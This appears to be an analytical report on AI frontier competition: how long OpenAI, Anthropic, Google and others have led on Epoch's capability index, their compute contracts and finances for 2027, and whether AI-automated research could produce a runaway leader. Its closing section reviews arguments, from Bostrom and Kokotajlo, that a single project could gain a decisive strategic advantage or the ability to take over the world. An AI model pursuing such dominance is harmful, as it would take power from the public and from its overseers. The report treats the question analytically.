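The next table lists every leading model, from GPT-4 onwards, that scored at least 3 points above any other firm's best model on its release date. All seven come from OpenAI. The table converts each lead into months at a rate of 6 points a year for GPT-4 and 14 for the rest, and the last column shows how long it actually took another firm to reach the same score.

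| Model | Nearest rival at release | Gap in points | Gap converted to months | Months until another firm matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Meta's LLaMA-65B | 16.5 | 33 | 11.6 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| o1 (December 2024) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.5 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | xAI's Grok 4 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
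| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 1.5 |

GPT-4's gap was the only very large one. Google's PaLM 2 reduced it to 11.5 points in May 2023. Anthropic's Claude 2 reduced it to 6.7 in July, and Claude Instant reduced it to 5.1 in August, where it stayed until Claude 3 Opus came out in February 2024. At the rate the frontier was advancing then, even 5.1 points equaled ten months of progress, so OpenAI was well ahead for all 352 days of its lead.

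The conversion nevertheless fails badly for GPT-4's lead on its release day. It implies that rivals needed almost three years to catch up, but they took 352 days. The best model outside OpenAI gained nearly 17 points in that time, almost three times the frontier's yearly rate, whereas the formula assumes that followers improve only as fast as the frontier. Rivals who start far behind can improve faster because reproducing known advances is easier than extending the frontier.

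GPT-4's scores are also rough. The 90% interval for the March 2023 version runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and Epoch scores the June 2023 version at only 121.9, less than a point above Claude Instant. OpenAI's lead in the second half of 2023 therefore depends partly on the March version's higher score, though GPT-4 Turbo's score of 126.0 supports it from the winter on.

The o1 case is the only other time a gap passed six months. On 17 December 2024, o1 scored 142.7. The best model from another firm, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, was six days old and scored 135.2. The 7.5-point difference equals 6.4 months of progress at 14 points a year.

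That lead lasted 34 days, until the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 139.7, which cut the gap to 3 points, or two and a half months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut it to 0.9 points on 24 February, and Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on 31 March. OpenAI's lead with o1-mini had also shrunk quickly the previous autumn, from 6.6 points on 12 September 2024 to 4.0 points twelve days later and 2.4 points by 22 October. Both leads came from training a model to reason at length, an approach that was new in September 2024 and that OpenAI was no longer alone in using by January.

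The o1 figure is less certain than it looks, for two reasons. First, Gemini 2.0 Flash has an unusually wide interval, from 124.3 to 136.9, and at the top of that range the gap would be under 6 points, short of the bar. Second, OpenAI had a stronger model, o3, that it had not yet released. Epoch AI's July data lists o3 as first published on 20 December 2024, three days after o1's release, although users could not get it until April 2025. The released version scored 7.3 points more than R1. OpenAI may therefore have been about six months ahead of DeepSeek in private on the day its public lead fell to two and a half months.

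GPT-5.5 Pro came close to the bar in April 2026, when it led Claude Opus 4.7 by 5.8 points. Claude Opus 4.8 reduced the gap to 4.0 points on 28 May, and Claude Fable 5 closed it on 9 June. More than half of the original gap came from the Pro version, since the ordinary GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by only 2.7 points, or a little over two months.

In five of the seven cases, a rival caught up sooner than the converted gap implied, and the shortfall was greatest for the largest gaps. Part of the reason is probably selection. Every score contains some error, and the largest measured gaps are likely to be those where the error favoured the leader. Timing explains another part. A gap measured on the leader's release day takes no account of what rivals have nearly finished, and Anthropic was already testing a stronger model when GPT-5.5 Pro came out. A small gap sometimes took longer to close. OpenAI's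 o3 was only 2.4 points ahead of Google's best model on its release in April 2025, yet no other firm reached its score for 7.1 months, the longest wait since GPT-4. (Grok 4 came within 0.2 points after less than three months.)

### How later estimates change the order

The record above ranks old models by Epoch's September 2026 estimates, which differ from earlier ones. Such revisions reorder the models at the very top, where margins are small, although Epoch AI writes that they rarely shuffle the rankings much. New leading models raised the top score by a median of only 2 points, and the 90% intervals of recent leaders usually extend 2 or 3 points to either side.

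Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro have swapped places in Epoch's scores at least once. A FutureSearch forecasting question about Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro gives Epoch scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro. In Epoch's July data, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 161.3 to 161.0, so the July study listed it as the current leader a month after Fable 5's release. Fable 5 was ahead again in the September data, by 162.5 to 161.7. The intervals around the two scores overlapped almost completely in both months. In July they were 158.4 to 170.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 158.2 to 169.2 for Fable 5.

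On the July order, Anthropic's last spell in the lead would shrink from 86 days to perhaps the two days between the releases of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's share of days in the lead since March 2023 would rise from 80% to as much as 87%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released on 19 February 2026, has moved more. In Epoch AI's data of late May, it scored 156.6, higher than any model available at its release, and held first place for two weeks until GPT-5.4 Pro came out. The July scores put it third on release and the September scores fourth. In November, Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page had it third again. Adding the two-week spell from the May data would split one of OpenAI's spells in two, which would raise the number of spells from ten to twelve and lower their median length from 85 days to 78. OpenAI's share of days would fall from 80% to 79%.

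It is uncertain how long OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 lasted, because Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by only 0.3 points and the interval for Opus's score runs from 122.1 to 128.9. If GPT-4 was actually ahead of Opus, OpenAI led until Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, which makes the lead 464 days rather than 352.

The estimated gaps between firms are no steadier across refits. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro put OpenAI ahead of any other firm's best model by 2.7 points (2.3 months) on the May data, 5.0 points (4.3 months) on the July data and 5.8 points (5.0 months) on the September data. The next refit could change how often a firm appears to have been six months ahead, but every refit so far has shown the same broad pattern of a few long OpenAI leads with short interruptions.

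The small margins also explain why former leaders drop so far down the list. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of 147 models when it came out in November 2025. A year later, Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page ranked it 55th of 240, though its score was still about 153.

### The same months on other rankings

OpenAI's dominance does not extend to Arena's text leaderboard, where the company led at no month-end from August 2025 to October 2026. These results come from the betting site Polymarket, which runs a monthly contract on which company has the top model with Arena's style correction switched off. DeFi Rate collected the settled contracts. Google led for six months, through January 2026, and Anthropic for the next eight, through September. Google retook the lead in October, and on November 24 traders gave it a 97% chance of leading at the end of that month too.

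OpenAI led in none of these months, but on the ECI it ranked first at nine of the 13 month-ends from August 2025 to August 2026. The same company led both rankings only four times: Google in November 2025 and Anthropic in June, July and August 2026.

First place also changed hands less often on Arena, with two changes of leader in the month-end rankings from August 2025 to October 2026. Monthly checks could easily miss a lead as short as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16 days on the ECI. But individual models also stayed first for longer. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early February 2026, and a version of it was still first at the end of June, when ten other models had higher ECI scores. Voters apparently kept liking its answers after newer models had overtaken it on hard tests, perhaps because several models already handle most voters' requests well.

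The Artificial Analysis index gives a result closer to the ECI's for the summer of 2026. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 17 July 2026) reports that Fable 5 had been in first place since 9 June, but that its lead fell from four points to one after OpenAI released GPT-5.6. The number of companies with a model above 50 on the index had risen from two to six in about six weeks. According to the article, one or two companies at a time had held the frontier for most of the period since late 2022, so having several companies close behind the leader was new on this measure.

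The base rate of OpenAI usually leading therefore applies only to the ECI. Someone who used it to bet on OpenAI in Arena contracts would have lost every month for more than a year.

### How far followers trail

The leader's distance from the followers can be very different from its lead over second place. As one measure of that distance, the table shows how far each company's best model was below the trend line that Epoch fitted through the record-setting reasoning models, converted into months at about 14 points a year. It covers every day from January 2025 to 13 August 2026, when the last models in the September data were released. Moonshot's figures start in July 2025.

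| Company | Closest to the trend | Farthest behind it | On 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 month ahead (April 2026) | 4 months (December 2025) | 2 months behind |
| Anthropic | level (June 2026) | 8 months (February 2025) | 2 months behind |
| Google | level (March 2025) | 8 months (August 2026) | 6 months behind |
| Moonshot | 5 months behind (July 2026) | 11 months (November 2025) | 6 months behind |
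| Alibaba | 4 months behind (July 2025) | 11 months (January 2025) | 7 months behind |
| xAI | 2 months behind (July 2025) | 12 months (April 2025) | 7 months behind |
| DeepSeek | 2 months behind (January 2025) | 12 months (July 2026) | 8 months behind |
| Meta | 6 months behind (April 2026) | 22 months (April 2026) | 8 months behind |

Meta's largest and smallest gaps both fall in April 2026, because the release of Muse Spark on 8 April moved the company from 22 months behind to 6. A large gap can mean that a developer's programme is failing or just that its flagship model is old. Meta's 22-month gap mostly reflected a failing programme. Google's 8-month gap in August 2026 looks more like the result of an old flagship, given how Gemini 4 did on other rankings in the autumn.

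OpenAI is the only company here that never fell more than four months behind the trend, which also helps explain why it kept regaining first place. Anthropic and Google have each been level with the trend at some times and eight months behind it at others.

Epoch's fit ends on 9 June 2026, so the distances after that date rely on extending the line. The extended line was close at first, giving 165.3 for 3 September, when GPT-6 Astra arrived with 166. For 19 November it gives 168.3, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.7 to 174.4, and the two leaders' reported score of 174 is near the top of that interval. If that score is comparable with the older ones, companies that only kept pace with the trend have lost several months relative to the leaders this autumn.

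Epoch AI found that China as a whole has lagged the United States by an average of seven months since 2023, with a low of four months and a high of 14. American companies developed every model that has held the top ECI score in that time. Epoch calculated the lag for each day by finding when the leading American model had last been no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within 1 point as equal. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

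That study's data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. In the September data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it on 27 January 2026, a little over nine months after o3's release. Applying Epoch's rule to the same data gives a lag of about seven months in mid-July 2026, just before Kimi K3 came out, and 4.4 months on the day of its release. By 13 August the lag had grown to 5.3 months because no better Chinese model had followed. These lags are still within the range of earlier years, with Kimi K3's near the low end.

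Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026, slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025. Both figures are shorter than the seven-month lag for Chinese models, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Much of the difference comes from Epoch's more generous catch-up rule for open-weight models, which counts a model as level with others that score well over 1 point higher. Meta's Llama models, which are open-weight but not Chinese, also kept the open-weight lag down in 2024.

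A seven-month lag between countries is consistent with a one-month gap between companies. Whether one company pulls well ahead of every rival depends only on its lead over the nearest one, which since early 2024 has almost always been another American company.

### How much weight ten spells can bear

Ten spells are too few to estimate the hazard rate precisely. If displacements arrived at random at a constant rate, ten in 42 months would be consistent with a rate of about 12% to 33% a month (a 90% interval). The separate rates for OpenAI and its rivals are even less certain, because each is based on five spells.

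The base rate for being well ahead is less reliable, because it depends almost entirely on whether 2023 counts as comparable. One firm was at least six months ahead on 386 of the 1,269 days, or 30%, but 352 of those days fell in the year after GPT-4's release. From 29 February 2024 onwards, one firm was that far ahead on only 34 of 917 days, or just under 4%.

Counting by calendar year makes large leads look common, because a six-month gap existed at some point in 2023, 2024 and 2025. But the 2025 gap comes entirely from o1's 34 days, which began in late 2024 and so also account for the gap on New Year's Eve that year. If OpenAI had released o1 two months earlier and DeepSeek had responded just as fast, there would have been a six-month gap on only one of the three New Year's Eves, rather than two.

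The later period seems a better guide to 2027, because GPT-4 had few serious competitors when it led, while several companies now have models within a few months of the frontier. Still, the 4% figure is too low to use without adjustment. It comes from one event, and GPT-5.5 Pro missed the threshold by little more than a point. Some refits have changed a model's score by more than that.

All of this data also comes from a period when people did most of the research and companies released most of their best models within months of developing them. It can't show how long leads would last if AI systems took over a large part of the research, or if developers held back their strongest models for a year at a time. Holding models back would look like a slowdown in the ECI.

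Since March 2023, no firm has pulled so far ahead that its rivals could not recover, but this is weak evidence about 2027. Even if the chance of such a lead had been 20% each year, there would be a 46% chance of seeing none by September 2026.

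## Compute, money and staff for 2027

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all enter 2027 with the chips and money to train a leading model. Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, also have very large numbers of chips. Based on resources alone, all five companies are in contention, but only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held the top ECI score since 2023.

The scarcest resource is compute, the processing power of AI chips, which developers need to train models, run experiments and serve customers. They describe it in gigawatts of electrical power or in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would do the same work.

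### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned about 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022, more than any other company, and that Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were the next largest owners. Roughly three quarters of Google's compute comes from TPUs, chips that Google designs itself, while the other big cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia. Google is therefore less exposed to Nvidia's prices and delivery dates than its rivals are.

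Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips rather than who uses them, and most frontier developers rent theirs. Ownership figures can also overstate how many chips a company's own researchers have available, since Google rents TPUs to Anthropic, and both Google and Meta run large consumer services on their chips.

SpaceX, for example, rents many of its AI chips to other developers. Its installed AI chips drew 1.4 gigawatts on 30 June 2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier, according to a company filing cited in *SpaceX* (Heffernan, 2026). On Elon Musk's September schedule, the company's Memphis sites would have about 1.2 million chips by the end of November. But Anthropic rents all of the older site, Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 chips, for $1.25 billion a month, and Google agreed to rent about 110,000 more chips from October for $920 million a month.

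Anthropic's payments to SpaceX will rise to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which should be in December. If Anthropic pays the same price per chip as Google for the additional capacity, the extra $1.85 billion a month would rent about 220,000 chips. By this rough estimate, Anthropic and Google would then have around 550,000 of SpaceX's 1.2 million chips, leaving little more than half for xAI, which SpaceX owns. SpaceX's total is therefore a poor measure of how many chips xAI has for its own models.

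### Capacity that can open in time

A data centre that opens in December 2027 can contribute little to models released in 2027, because developers need months to train and test a model after the chips start working. Capacity running by about that summer matters most.

Much of OpenAI's announced capacity will come later than that. The cloud company TensorWave will supply it with 457 megawatts of AMD chips, starting in the first half of 2027 and finishing by early 2028, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. The Stargate site in New Mexico is still under construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100 equivalents there, roughly twenty times the compute of Colossus 1, but not until the end of 2028. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports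 the largest deal, but leasing a campus doesn't mean any chips are running there.

Politics could further delay some of OpenAI's capacity. On 19 November Texas approved a gas plant of almost 2.6 gigawatts for Stargate Frontier, a campus already well under construction. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) also reports that the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, promised during her campaign to pause all data-centre permits until the state has new rules. Frontier already has its permit, so a pause would probably hurt sites at an earlier stage more. *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that since the November elections OpenAI has discussed revising its capacity expectations for 2027. Radar Digital is a small outlet, but its report is consistent with the events in Texas.

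Musk wants SpaceX to add 10 gigawatts of capacity in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* describes an analysis that finds this feasible if nearly everything goes right. The company added one gigawatt in the year to June 2026, so it would have to build ten times as fast. It also has to stop using its temporary gas turbines by July 2027. A large increase seems likely, but reaching the full 10 gigawatts does not.

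These gigawatt figures measure different things, so adding them together would be a mistake. The figure in SpaceX's filing is the power that installed chips draw, the figure in a gas permit is generating capacity, and the figure in a campus lease is the power the site might use one day.

### What Anthropic's prospectus reveals

Anthropic has disclosed more about its compute than its rivals because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) describes the main contracts in the prospectus's October version.

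| Partner | Chips | Amount | Timing | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google's TPUs | About $161 billion | Some in 2026, more from 2027 | Only after a default |
| Google and other TPU suppliers | TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | 2028–2031 | Not stated |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Full capacity in December 2026 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
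| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a breach by Google |
| Amazon | Amazon's Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a breach, or for undelivered parts |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | In a few cases, such as late delivery |
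| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly |
| AMD | AMD | Over $20 billion | First chips in 2027 | Only after a breach by AMD |

The SpaceX contract is the least secure. Either side can give 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, so from about April SpaceX could take back capacity that Anthropic already uses and give it to xAI. SpaceX would lose up to $37 billion a year in rent, so it is unlikely to do this unless xAI badly needs the chips.

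Other suppliers also compete with Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and, like Microsoft, rent it computing power, resell Claude and offer competing models. Those contracts are hard to break, so in 2027 late delivery is a bigger danger than a supplier cutting Anthropic off. The TPUs arrive gradually. Epoch AI describes a loan for some of the racks that pays out in about 16 stages as they arrive, with around $24 billion expected to be paid out by summer 2027.

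Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November lists total commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The total is a poor guide to spending in 2027. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that only $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September, and about half falls due after 2030. Still, $69.8 billion averages $17.5 billion a quarter, compared with the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. About $5 billion of that third-quarter spending went on short-term rentals at high prices, so a dollar should buy more compute under the long contracts.

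Anthropic can afford this. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Pejic puts the new money from its November listing and a private share sale at $107 billion. Together, these sums are more than three times what falls due in the year. Chips and power will probably limit Anthropic in 2027 long before money does.

According to the prospectus, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion (27%) to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free users accounted for at most another 7%. That leaves at least $5.9 billion for training, research and the staff's own use of Claude, about five times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic runs all its chips as one pool and has more demand from customers than it can meet, so it will lose sales by using chips for research in 2027.

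### Why the revenue figures are not comparable

OpenAI has similarly large spending plans, with about $750 billion in commitments by Parekh's count, but less revenue. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, while Anthropic took in $16.96 billion.

Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud partners differently. Anthropic includes the full price in its revenue, while OpenAI leaves out the share that the partner keeps, according to Minval's Russian version of an article from *The Economist*. If a customer pays $100 for a model and the cloud company keeps $20 (an invented share), both developers are left with $80, but Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while OpenAI records $80 of revenue.

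According to the prospectus, partner fees and marketing together took 19% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Even if all of that were partner fees, and the percentage were the same in the third quarter, counting revenue the way OpenAI does would lower Anthropic's third-quarter figure from $17.0 billion to about $13.7 billion. Anthropic would still be at least 37% ahead of OpenAI, compared with 70% on the published figures.

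Annualised revenue, a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year, is even less reliable. In October, OpenAI gave a figure of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). The higher figure is hard to reconcile with $10 billion in revenue for July to September. At $70 billion a year, September alone would have brought in $5.8 billion, leaving July and August with slightly less per month than OpenAI had earned in the spring. Parekh more recently wrote that OpenAI is heading towards $70 billion, and he puts Anthropic's current rate at $81 billion.

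Comparisons of the losses are similarly flawed, because Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter includes the cost of paying staff in shares, whereas OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss is calculated from an adjusted margin. On adjusted figures, Anthropic had a profit margin of 15% and OpenAI had a loss of 109% of revenue. The companies may adjust their figures differently, but no plausible difference in method would close that gap.

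OpenAI can probably still pay for a leading model in 2027. Its last private round valued it at $1.25 trillion, so it could raise $100 billion by selling about 8% of itself, or 16% if investors halved that valuation. Pejic is right that a lower valuation would embarrass the company, but it could still buy chips. Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 in late November to more than $110 by 1 December, which raised its implied value from about $1.2 trillion to roughly $1.6 trillion. Because share prices can move this much in a week, they are poor evidence about which company will have the better model.

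Anthropic has already overtaken OpenAI in revenue. Minval puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13 billion, almost three times Anthropic's, and forecasts $35 billion for OpenAI and $53 billion for Anthropic in 2026. Coding agents caused most of that reversal. OpenAI has since cut prices, and its sales to businesses doubled between the second and third quarters.

### Staff

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, up about 170% in a year. Headcount is only a rough measure of research strength, because it includes sales staff and lawyers and because new researchers take time to become useful.

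A small group can matter more than thousands of ordinary hires. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and five years later it is level with OpenAI on the ECI. Competition for such people remains intense. *Fortune* reported on 1 December that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down. He would have little reason to ask this unless many of Anthropic's recruits also had offers from competitors. A lead that depends on a few researchers is therefore less secure than one that depends on chips under contract until 2033.

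### How well resources predict rank

Training compute alone does not determine how models rank. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month apart in the summer of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much training compute, but GPT-5 scored 2.9 points higher. The table shows both models and three later Chinese ones, using Epoch's July 2026 scores.

| Model | Release | Training operations (estimate) | ECI |
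|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.7 |

The 90% intervals around the scores of Grok 4 (144.7 to 153.7) and GPT-5 (147.3 to 156.3) overlap heavily, so GPT-5 may not have been the better model. But even a tie would count against the idea that the largest training run produces the best model, unless the compute estimates for the two models, which Epoch labels speculative, are wrong by a very large factor.

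DeepSeek V4 Pro passed Grok 4 with about a fiftieth of the compute. It had the usual advantages of a follower, including nine more months of improvements in method. The Chinese models are therefore good evidence that a company can follow the frontier on little compute, but no evidence that it can lead that way.

The compute a developer has for all its research may matter more than the compute it uses in the final training run, because developers also try out many ideas on smaller models and abandon some large runs. A rough calculation shows how much compute could be left for this. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, 220,000 H100s, about as many chips as Colossus 1 has, would complete GPT-5's training in nine days and Grok 4's in a little over two months. A company with that many chips could train a GPT-5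 and have almost the whole year left for experiments. If OpenAI used its remaining compute well, the small size of the final run would be a poor guide to how much research went into the model.

Anthropic's accounts fit this reply, since at least two thirds of its compute spending goes on training, research and internal use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also uses a broad measure, estimating all the compute that five large developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models). Total use is a better measure than chip ownership or the compute used in a single training run. Even so, a close match between total use and rank would be hard to interpret, because a successful model also makes it easier for a company to raise money for chips.

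Google owns the most compute and designs most of its own chips, but it has rarely led the ECI. This may be partly because much of its compute serves search, other products and cloud customers. Its decision to rent 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX suggests that even Google is short of capacity.

Meta was one of the four largest owners of compute at the end of 2025, yet by early April 2026 its best model was 22 months behind the frontier trend. A shortage of chips can't be the main reason, although Meta also needs many of them for its social networks and advertising. Muse Spark then brought Meta within 3.3 points of the leading model in Epoch's July data. Heffernan reports that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana had 1.6 gigawatts of working capacity in October, more than all of SpaceX had in June.

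Meta fell behind the frontier despite having plenty of compute, but that compute probably helped it recover in a single release. Companies seem to need a certain amount of compute to compete at the frontier, and those with less follow several months behind. Among companies with enough, the ranking probably depends mostly on methods and people.

### What the inputs imply for each developer

Anthropic has the strongest finances of the specialist AI companies and the clearest increase in compute during the first half of 2027. Its main weakness is that it depends on competitors for nearly all its chips. OpenAI has comparable commitments but much heavier losses, and more of its known new capacity arrives late in 2027 or afterwards. It also spreads its research across image generation, voice, a home speaker and a humanoid robot, while Anthropic concentrates on code and on models that operate other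 software. That focus gives Anthropic some advantage when compute is scarce, though a broad index like the ECI also measures strengths outside coding.

Google is the hardest of the three to rule out for 2027 because it doesn't need outside investors or Nvidia to keep training large models. If the Gemini 4 models show that Google has become better at using its compute, its chance of leading is higher than its 3% share of past days in first place.

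xAI and Meta have enough chips to lead, but neither has yet turned them into a top ECI score. xAI would gain the most from new capacity if SpaceX gets anywhere near its target, and it could reclaim chips from Anthropic as well. Either company could plausibly hold first place for a few weeks in 2027. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are more likely to stay a few months behind, since their known training runs are much smaller.

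Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore look best placed on compute, money and staff, with no clear leader among them. There is also little reason to expect spending alone to put any of the three six months ahead. Anthropic's commitments are only about a fifth larger than OpenAI's, and Grok 4 did not surpass GPT-5 despite using nearly eight times as much training compute, by Epoch's estimates.

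## Whether AI-led research could turn a small lead into a large one

Chips and money alone are unlikely to put one developer far ahead in 2027, but AI-led research could in principle. A developer with better models can use them to speed up its research and build still better models sooner, so a small lead could grow with each round. The evidence so far suggests AI-led research will mostly speed up all the leading developers together. A firm would probably also need a large advantage in compute, or a way to keep its discoveries from rivals, to get well ahead.

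### Who expects a runaway leader, and who doubts it

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and so cause an "intelligence explosion". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what such an explosion would mean for the first project to achieve one. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology and other things, that is large enough for its owner to dominate the world and too large for rivals to recover from.

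Bostrom's critics replied that one project was unlikely to out-invent everyone else combined, and that progress would probably be gradual and spread over many projects. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could win even if progress was gradual. He assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead would be 0.3 to 3 years, which a technology company could plausibly gain.

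A project with a small lead could widen it by keeping its discoveries private. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all public discoveries plus its own private ones. The project with the most private discoveries therefore works slightly faster, and its private stock grows faster than anyone else's. It can pull ahead this way without making more discoveries than the rest of the world. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would end up able to take over the world at 30% or more.

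He later withdrew the argument, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If a strong tailwind provides most of the acceleration for both, the distance grows only slightly, and the time between them shrinks a lot. The tailwind stands for public discoveries, which in his example supply 90% of the leader's new ideas.

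Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He had borrowed the forecast of a sped-up Industrial Revolution from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who found such an advantage plausible for a major country but not for a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company might gain control of a government instead of fighting one.

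*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that once AI systems can do all AI research, feedback could accelerate software progress even without more chips. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but past data suggest that the extra AI labour could outweigh this. Training a new model takes months and testing an idea often takes a lot of compute, but Eth and Davidson expect both obstacles to shrink as software improves, because better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* adds that many improvements to finished models depend mainly on clever ideas and need few large experiments.

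Experts disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, some participants thought an extreme acceleration was possible, while others saw AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on the workshop, describes automated AI research as a potential source of major strategic surprise.

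Anthropic has told investors in its amended share prospectus that each version of Claude helps build the next, and that internal use is "further strengthening our leadership position", as Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. But faster research does not necessarily widen Anthropic's lead. If OpenAI gets equally good research agents a month after Anthropic, its research will speed up by the same amount a month later.

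### A small model of a lead

A little algebra separates the two claims. Let x be a developer's accumulated progress, counted in months of work at today's speed, and let s(x) be its research speed, which is 1 today. Then

dx/dt = s(x)

If a follower takes exactly the same path as the leader τ months later, its lag in time stays at τ. The gap in capability is whatever the leader achieves in τ months, roughly τ times its research speed s(x), so that gap widens as research speeds up. Kokotajlo's analogy of two cars describes this case if the wind is left out.

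Now add spillover, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Suppose that it closes the gap g at a rate c per month:

change in the gap per month = s(x of leader) − s(x of follower) − c × g ≈ (s′(x) − c) × g

Here s′(x) is how much research speeds up with each additional month's worth of progress. The gap grows only if s′(x) is larger than c.

Suppose research speed doubles with every 12 months' worth of progress, and spillover alone would halve any gap in 6 months. Then s′(x) is (ln 2 ÷ 12) × s(x), and c is ln 2 ÷ 6. s′(x) exceeds c when s(x) is greater than 2, so the gap starts to grow once research runs at more than twice its normal speed. The table shows the gap for a leader that starts one month ahead, measured in months of work at today's speed.

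| Leader's research speed | Months after the start | Gap without spillover | Gap with spillover | Follower's lag with spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × normal | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 31 days |
| 2 × normal | 9 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 11 days |
| 5 × normal | 14 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 6 days |
| 8 × normal | 15 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 5 days |

With spillover, the gap shrinks by more than a quarter before it starts to grow, and it returns to its original size only when progress reaches about five times normal speed. By then the follower is six days behind. Without spillover, the gap grows much more, but the follower stays 31 days behind.

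So feedback alone can't put one of two otherwise identical developers six months ahead in time, but it can give the leader a large advantage in capability. At eight times normal speed and without spillover, the leader would be ahead by 6.7 months of progress at today's rate. That is almost 8 points on the ECI, enough to count as well ahead by the current threshold. At the frontier's new speed, the same gap would amount to less than a month. The gap in points matters more to someone worried about power, because a rival that is 31 days behind might be helpless for those 31 days, while the lag in time matters more to someone asking who will lead next quarter.

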